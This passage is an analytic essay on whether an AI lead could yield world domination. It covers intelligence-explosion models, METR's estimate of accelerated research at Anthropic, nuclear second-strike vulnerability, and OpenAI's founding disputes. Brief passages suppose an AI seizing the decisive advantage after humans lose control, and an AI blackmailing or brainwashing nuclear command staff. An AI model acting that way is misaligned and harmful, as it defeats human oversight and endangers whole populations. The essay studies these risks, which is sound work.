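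Kokotajlo also has to assume that if research speeds up 10 to 100 times, leaks will not speed up as much. He argues that people and institutions would be much the same as now, and notes that the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb despite its spies. But stolen model weights would save a rival far more work than a stolen bomb design did. His assumption about money has also become harder to defend. He expected a leading project to survive for about five years on funding from investors, a parent company or a government, and cited the AI company DeepMind, which was losing about $1 billion a year. At its current rate, Anthropic would spend $200 billion on computing in five years. A company that needs so much will probably have to sell something, although it could sell its older models and keep the best for its own research.

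Kokotajlo also imagines the lead shrinking to six months, which he miscalculates as equal to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

The argument also requires factories to speed up along with research. Otherwise, a project four months ahead will have plans for better weapons but not the weapons. Kokotajlo calls the essay an argument by analogy and admits he is not very confident in it. The essay's most convincing part is the model of hoarding, which requires no sudden jump in ability and gives the leader an advantage for as long as its rivals keep publishing.

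### A gap or a threshold

Many people who want to win the race seem to imagine a threshold level of AI that can dominate anyone who has not reached it. If they are right, a project that crosses the threshold one week before its rival could win everything, provided it acts within that week. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the size of the gap between two projects may matter instead. If so, a one-week lead is worth almost nothing unless progress is extraordinarily fast.

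If the winner needed to be 15 levels ahead, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a six-month lead would be enough only if AI advanced a level every 12 days. The levels are invented, but the example shows how fast AI would have to improve for the gap view to be right.

They give reasons to think a large gap would be hard to open. Citing work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, they suggest that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and that robotics may not advance fast enough to produce them in time. Citing Brundage and Werner, they add that each further step at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, which makes leading harder than catching up. Followers may also be able to steal or imitate the leader's models. However, better algorithms might let each generation of AI create a still more efficient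 one, which could outweigh the growing need for computing power and data.

The gap view is more plausible for most kinds of power. Having a slightly better general or weapons designer does not make an opponent helpless. A threshold is easier to imagine for a specific ability, such as breaking into every rival's computers, because the first project to have it might use it to stop the others from ever catching up. But its success would still depend on the rivals' defenses, and a rival a few weeks behind would have AI to help with its own.

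### How fast an intelligence explosion could go

So the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast AI improves. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas get harder to find as research goes on. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have written a reply. Ord's paper explains the economics behind this dispute, including a model by Davidson and other colleagues.

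Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers do twice as much research. In the model, *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

*λ* measures how much progress additional researchers add. It is at most 1, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the two are equal, capability grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. If *β* is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *λ* is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's example. The model treats computing power as fixed, so an explosion would not require new chip factories.

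Ord objects that the model treats improvement as continuous. A new AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor, and Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Adding better tools to an existing model may take seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

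If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, there can be only a limited number of improvements before any given date, so capability cannot reach infinity however large each improvement is. Ord thinks a more likely course has several phases:

1. Progress begins at the pace of human researchers.
2. AI does more and more of the work, and progress accelerates.
3. The loop gets as short as it can, and progress continues at a new, much faster exponential rate.
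4. Progress levels off as AI approaches some limit of its hardware, algorithms or training data.

While progress accelerates, a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable, but it stops gaining value when progress settles at its new rate. If capability then doubled every month, a six-month lead would keep the frontrunner 64 times as capable as its rival. When progress levels off, a rival six months behind catches up almost completely, provided it is heading for the same limit. A frontrunner would therefore have a limited time to turn its lead into a permanent advantage.

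Ord does not find this reassuring, because even the constant tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' cautious case could be dangerously fast. Ord also expects AI that improves AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### The evidence of late 2026

Acceleration has begun in at least one company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a broad index of benchmarks as they did between March 2024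 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

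Doubling the speed of progress is far too little by itself to produce a runaway leader. If capability had been doubling once a year and now doubled every six months, a six-month lead would make the leader 2 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.4 times. Anthropic also seems to be short of Bostrom's crossover. If progress is 1.9 times the old pace and AI's added help accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, that help contributes 0.72 of the 1.9, or a little under two-fifths of current progress. This estimate is crude because AI was already giving some help before October 2025, but people and computing power still seem to have accounted for much of the improvement.

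The trend favors the leader more than the present level does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Ord's analysis is a reason for caution about such extrapolations, because measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that even the company concerned can be slow to recognize the change, and a government watching from outside would probably recognize it later still.

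METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's model includes this kind of hoarding, which helps the leader. The redactions are good evidence that a leading company will keep its methods to itself once they speed up its research.

The falling cost of AI does more to help followers. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question,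 and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $77 million in a year and $6 million in two. Many others can soon afford to do whatever a frontier AI system can do, provided they can get a model of the same quality, so a monopoly on any particular ability is likely to be short. The economist Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leaders benefit too, since frontier models are getting better as well as cheaper to run. That seems right, and it means falling costs will not close the gap between the leaders and those behind them.

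The same estimate gives a rough idea of the lead that Christiano's objection would require today. If the price of thinking falls 13-fold each year, the amount a dollar buys doubles about every 3.2 months. A six-month lead would then give the frontrunner 3.6 times as much thinking per dollar, and a 250-fold advantage would take a lead of about 26 months. If progress became twice as fast, 13 months would be enough.

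No company has a visible lead anywhere near that long. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, a Google model took first place in late October 2026. Three weeks later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Google's newest. When first place changes hands within weeks, the leaders are probably no more than a few months apart. Their spending is also diverging slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's rises by about a third each year. At that rate, the ratio would take eight years to grow tenfold.

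Rankings of public models are the best evidence against a runaway leader, but they could miss a company that kept its strongest model for its own research and sold only older ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models. The race is close for now, and the current pace of research favors followers. If research became several times faster and the leader kept the results to itself, the few months that now separate the companies could become a very large gap.

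### From advantage to singleton

A project could have the best AI and still have no decisive advantage. Grace notes that copies of one system might together be more capable than all of humanity and yet belong to many owners, each using them for its own ends. New technologies usually spread this way. Whoever invented writing, for example, would have been foolish to hoard it in the hope of seizing power. AI companies sell access to their models much as Grace describes, but they usually keep the weights and could withdraw the service, so a customer that depends on a rival's AI is less independent than one that owns a copy.

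Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. One reason is the lower aversion to risk that Larks mentioned when discussing the bomb. Another is that members of a human group may split or betray one another, whereas copies of an AI could all be loyal to the same goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, which is the leader's best chance of opening a large gap, also makes loss of control more likely, so the AI itself may end up with the advantage.

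SteveG, another member of the reading group, doubts that a dominant AI could remain the only one, since somebody could always build another and keep it hidden. Sebastian Hagen replies that it wouldn't need to be the only one, because it could tolerate any number of others as long as it watched them and intervened before they became too powerful. A singleton might then interfere very little with ordinary life. Kokotajlo similarly imagines a winner that declines to take over and helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. But to enforce any limit on its rivals' power, the winner must be able to stop them even when they resist, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

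## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, even by the United States, which has thousands more. The political scientist James Fearon gives this example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's civilians. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield.

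To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the first builder of superintelligence would need both better weapons and a way to stop its nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. The United States did not face this second problem in the 1940s until the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

### What the attacker would have to do

A second-strike force is the part of a nuclear arsenal that would survive an attack and could hit back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat one. The attacker could destroy all the weapons, cut the links between the weapons and the people who command them, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

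Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, background noise hides engine sounds, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous for an attacker. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under nets and move at night or beneath heavy cloud.

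The command system is a more tempting target, because AI is already good at finding weaknesses in software. But nuclear states isolate much of this equipment from outside networks, keep several backups and put some command bunkers 700 meters underground. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would mainly give the attacker more time. Even killing the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed, and Russia reportedly still has a Cold War system for launching its missiles if nobody is left to give the order.

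Missile defense has to pick out warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Without a good missile defense, the attacker must find the submarines, find the trucks, destroy the missiles in their silos and prevent the rival from launching when it detects the attack. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each task, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

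### Fifteen warheads

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker disables 95 percent of them. In most wars this would be an overwhelming victory, but 15 warheads remain, enough to destroy 15 cities. If *N* is the size of the arsenal, *d* the share that the attacker disables and *m* the share of the rest that it shoots down, the average number of warheads that arrive is

*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*).

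The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If it fired all 44 at the 15 warheads, about three at each, one or two warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about one in five. These estimates favor the defense because they ignore decoys and assume that the interceptors do not all fail for the same reason.

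To do without missile defense, the attacker would need to be almost perfect.

| Chance of disabling each warhead | Warheads left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |

The last column assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', which is wrong in two ways. Many warheads share a submarine, so all 15 survivors might be on one that the attacker missed. All 300 might also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the command system, that would let the attacker disable them together. A superintelligence would probably be most dangerous through a shared flaw like this, because finding it takes more thought than hardware. Exploiting it would still be a gamble, since a 90 percent chance of disabling everything leaves a 10 percent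 chance of facing the whole arsenal.

### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability will last

Fearon argues that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, could end mutual vulnerability only by enabling a reliable disarming attack or a nearly perfect defense, and he expects neither. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could not rehearse it against the real target. AI might produce better simulations, but nobody would know whether they were accurate.

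Some of the limits Fearon describes would apply to any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no machine can predict the result. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer.

The defender also does not need AI as good as the attacker's. It can build decoys, cover roads with netting and drive its trucks faster. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, AI would help with hiding as well as finding, for example by running underwater drones that imitate submarines. The essay predicts that any decisive lead in this contest would be brief and hard to recognize.

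But defenders do not always adapt in time. Winter-Levy notes that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. In the 1980s, according to Pimpale, it could track almost all the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never large enough for a disarming attack, but the Soviet Union was slow to respond to a serious weakness.

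Fearon's argument is weakest where it depends on people. He considers an AI that gets around an isolated command system by blackmailing or brainwashing the people who run it, and he admits he is not sure what anyone could do about that.

### What the winner would win

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), an article on the Institute for Law and AI's website, argues that what winning the race would mean depends more on nuclear deterrence than on AGI itself. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives. But if AGI threatens to break deterrence, nuclear states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate, putting everyone in danger no matter who wins.

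A nuclear-armed rival could give more people the authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a signal to hold fire. A weak state could even threaten to detonate its whole stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could stop, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would deter the attacker. These measures would make an accidental war more likely but a disarming attack much harder.

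Goldstein and Salib are persuasive about countries with nuclear weapons, but most countries have none. A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and a United States that had lost the race could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner might therefore be able to dominate much of the world while leaving a handful of nuclear states alone. That would be an alarming amount of power, but less than is claimed in step 1.

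### Aschenbrenner's claim and the price of an interceptor

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would let whoever leads the race defeat even nuclear states. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, he compares the leader's advantage to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

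Aschenbrenner expects the leader in the race to use better sensors to find submarines, sabotage nuclear forces with vast numbers of tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites the Gulf War, but it is evidence only about conventional war, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. That leaves about three, which might have destroyed Israel if they had carried nuclear warheads instead of conventional ones.

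Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a rival has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker will run out of money trying to protect itself from retaliation. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stay the same, the attacker can afford to keep building interceptors.

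Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies to show how much AI might save. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the spending would remain. Rockets would then be two or three times cheaper, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. Pimpale expects further savings on components, some of which sell for many times the price of their parts. These savings could be large, but his example needs prices to fall a hundredfold, which is far more than the accounts support.

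In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would also need two to five years to build the necessary systems. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. For the leading country to succeed, its rival would have to fall further behind, stay behind for years and fail to protect itself while the leader launched satellites and interceptors.

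### From invention to military strength

A country with brilliant weapons designs would still have to build the weapons and equip an army with them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied earlier general-purpose technologies with Allan Dafoe, argues that inventions such as electricity take years or decades to spread. As the Modern War Institute summarizes his view, a country's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it.

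Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, describes the same difficulty. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports his view that the effect of AI on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an unprepared organization to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon explains that assimilation takes so long because a new weapon requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions, and the people who make those decisions often want different things.

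The diffusion argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could produce a dominant army within weeks. The argument is weaker for software, which needs no factory and can spread quickly. A superintelligence might also help reorganize the army, or direct a new force of robots without needing the existing army's cooperation.

Slow adoption can hurt the defender as well. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so the field makes a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building 12 new missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensors would be 50 years ahead of what its designers should have expected at the end of its service life. A navy could build decoys faster than a new fleet, but it would first have to realize that it needed them.

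### Whether people could judge the odds

Rendall and colleagues quote a broader objection from Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". Trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

Fearon thinks discussion becomes impossible if we assume that a superintelligence can do anything physics allows. Every defense would then be useless, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI projects at once. Even racing would make no sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such a machine. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

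Fearon cannot rule out methods nobody has thought of, but human ignorance is not evidence that such methods exist. That ignorance would also be a problem for the attacker. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If people cannot judge what a superintelligence can do, the president could not check the claim. The AI might be able to win a war but unable to persuade its owner to start one. The owner's doubt would no longer protect the rival if the AI made the decision itself, either because its owner had delegated it or because humans had lost control.

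Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that fears a disarming attack may be quick to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if such an attack is impossible.

### Victory at an acceptable cost

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly be willing to use it. If an attacker destroyed 285 of a rival's 300 warheads, the remaining 15 could still destroy 15 of the attacker's cities, a loss few governments would accept. Pimpale suggests that a dictatorship, or a country already at war, might accept losing one or two.

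Some leaders also care about deaths on the other side. Cold War planners expected fallout from an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces to kill tens of millions of people. Pimpale estimates that more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, a level governments have accepted in other wars. This is one of the more worrying parts of his argument, because such weapons would weaken a restraint that doesn't depend on fear of retaliation.

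To dominate the world, the attacker would have to disarm every other nuclear state, either all at once or one after another. If it disarmed them one after another, the remaining states would know they were targets too.

A state might avoid these harms by proving that it could disarm its rival and demanding surrender. But the proof would probably reveal something about the state's methods, which the rival could then try to block. The rival might also treat the threat as a bluff and refuse to surrender. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country that expects to lose its independence has reason to accept very high risk.

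### Outgrowing or subverting a rival

The leader might try to win without fighting, by becoming so rich that its rival no longer matters. Aschenbrenner thinks AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one then grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. After *t* years the leader's economy is

(1.30 / 1.03)^*t*

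times as large as its rival's, or about ten times as large after a decade. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy points out, and the United States still cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital. The imaginary leader would need nearly 12 years to get that far ahead.

After 20 years the leader's economy would be about 100 times as large, and it could perhaps afford defenses that look absurd today. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a nuclear state without comparable AI will eventually lose its power, and that its weapons only delay this. That could be true, but 20 years would also give rivals a long time to copy or steal the leader's AI.

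Persuasion might be faster. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Fearon calls it fanciful to expect AI to persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wants. He thinks AI-written propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful, as social media already has. He seems right about whole populations, especially if both sides have capable AI and each can expose what the other is doing.

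But an attacker would not have to persuade everyone. Deterrence requires leaders who are willing to retaliate, and a country whose leaders had been bribed, blackmailed or won over might keep all 300 warheads and never use them. Submarines and decoys would not protect against this, or against a company or small group that used a superintelligence to take over its own country.

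## The founding of OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, worried that AGI would give total power to a company or the person in charge of it. They started OpenAI in 2015 because they feared that Google would build AGI first. Within two years they suspected one another of wanting sole control.

The founders' private messages became public largely because one of them, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, sued the others in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court case and others that OpenAI released in its own defense. Each side had reason to publish the messages that helped its case, but the founders wrote the early emails years before anyone was planning a lawsuit.

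### Someone other than Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build AGI, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

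A month later he proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The plan was meant to keep AGI from one company, but these five people would have decided what to do whenever it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Altman reasoned that AGI was coming regardless, that it mattered a great deal who built it first, and that his group would be a better builder than Google. Any capable group can make the same argument for itself. They may all be sincere, but they can't all be the most trustworthy, and each new group adds a competitor.

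The founders probably knew the argument from its best-known source, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to a reader's comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman had both read the book and met Bostrom by the end of 2015. Altman may also have shaped his pitch to appeal to Musk, a rich donor known to fear AI. Musk's fear, at least, seems to have been real. In February 2016 he told colleagues that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was likely to pass 10 percent. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

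Musk also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That is sensible advice for most businesses, but if every company in a race follows it, they will all go faster than they need to.

OpenAI and DeepMind were soon bidding for the same people. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

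### Openness as a temporary remedy

OpenAI's first plan for preventing a monopoly was to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in a draft reply to a magazine in March 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Nobody would be far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

But the founders did not intend to publish everything forever. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded an email from a critic who warned that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accepted much of this. He replied that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. So it would make sense to become less open as AI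 got closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it attracted researchers, and Musk answered "Yup" to his email.

Sutskever's reason for secrecy differs from the one in step 4. He wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from reckless people rather than protect the project from its rivals. Outsiders would struggle to tell which motive a company had, because either one would lead it to stop publishing.

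The founders soon had the other motive too. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company to a government project, with no date for the last stage. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, pointed out that Google could copy any published advance and apply it on a much larger scale, so a laboratory that published its research but couldn't afford to compete might be helping Google "for free".

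### Bostrom on the price of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed with the founders that openness makes a monopoly less likely. If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.

A close race also leaves the leader less room to slow down. Bostrom imagines that making an AI system controllable takes six months of work, which can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a one-year lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by any rival that skipped it. A safety method that made the AI a hundred times slower would cause the same problem.

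A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will skip the work. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of being that reckless, independently of the others. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one is reckless is

1 − 0.9^*n*,

which is 27 percent for three rivals and 88 percent for twenty.

Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Even if they did balance one another, people might still not be safe. He noted that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

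His most awkward point for OpenAI is that a project's openness gives nobody a reason to believe it will share advanced AI if it can close whenever it likes. Such a project could try to get the best of both policies by publishing early, when doing so is fairly harmless, and closing later. In private, Sutskever had described this policy and Musk had approved it, so OpenAI's early openness could not have reassured a rival who knew about it.

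Bostrom preferred openness about safety methods, goals and governance. He also suggested that competitors hold shares in one another, since a company that benefits from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. Publishing code does much less to remove the motive to race.

Bostrom tentatively thought that tighter competition would, on balance, increase existential risk, partly because he thought a singleton could prevent arms races and other coordination failures. People who fear a dictatorship more than a loss of control could accept most of his analysis and still choose openness. OpenAI's founders feared both outcomes, and no publication policy could fully protect them from both.

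### The quarrel over control

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. Although OpenAI had been founded to keep any one company from getting too far ahead, Sutskever now wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a startup's new chip.

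The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the role of chief executive. In an email in September 2017, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His share of the votes would fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16 members.

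However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition, so his majority would have shrunk only if he allowed it.

On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure under negotiation gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it as AGI came closer. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk was concerned that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

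They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the problem of control earlier.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others either left or committed to the nonprofit. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after warning that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that every other company would become irrelevant.

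The email is also relevant to step 5 of the argument, because it discusses whether people inside a project could restrain its leader. Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 partly tested OpenAI's internal checks. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever then signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he later testified, he feared the company would be destroyed. Altman came back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Altman disputes that he was dishonest, and the board may have judged him wrongly. Either way, the directors had the formal power to remove him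 but could not keep him out. A board would probably find it even harder to remove someone who controlled a superintelligence.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of breaking their promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the public good. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He said he had not opposed a for-profit arm, as long as it had a profit limit and ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out".

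Altman's account of the founding was similar. He testified that AGI should not be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that it might pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk had promised his control would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman was a defendant describing his accuser, so his memory of the conversations may be selective. But Musk put the proposed board rules in writing, and they support the worry that his control could have lasted.

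The documents also embarrassed Musk's opponents, and they show that fear of a dictatorship was not the founders' only motive. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". Another note, apparently also Brockman's, reads, "What will take me to $1B?"

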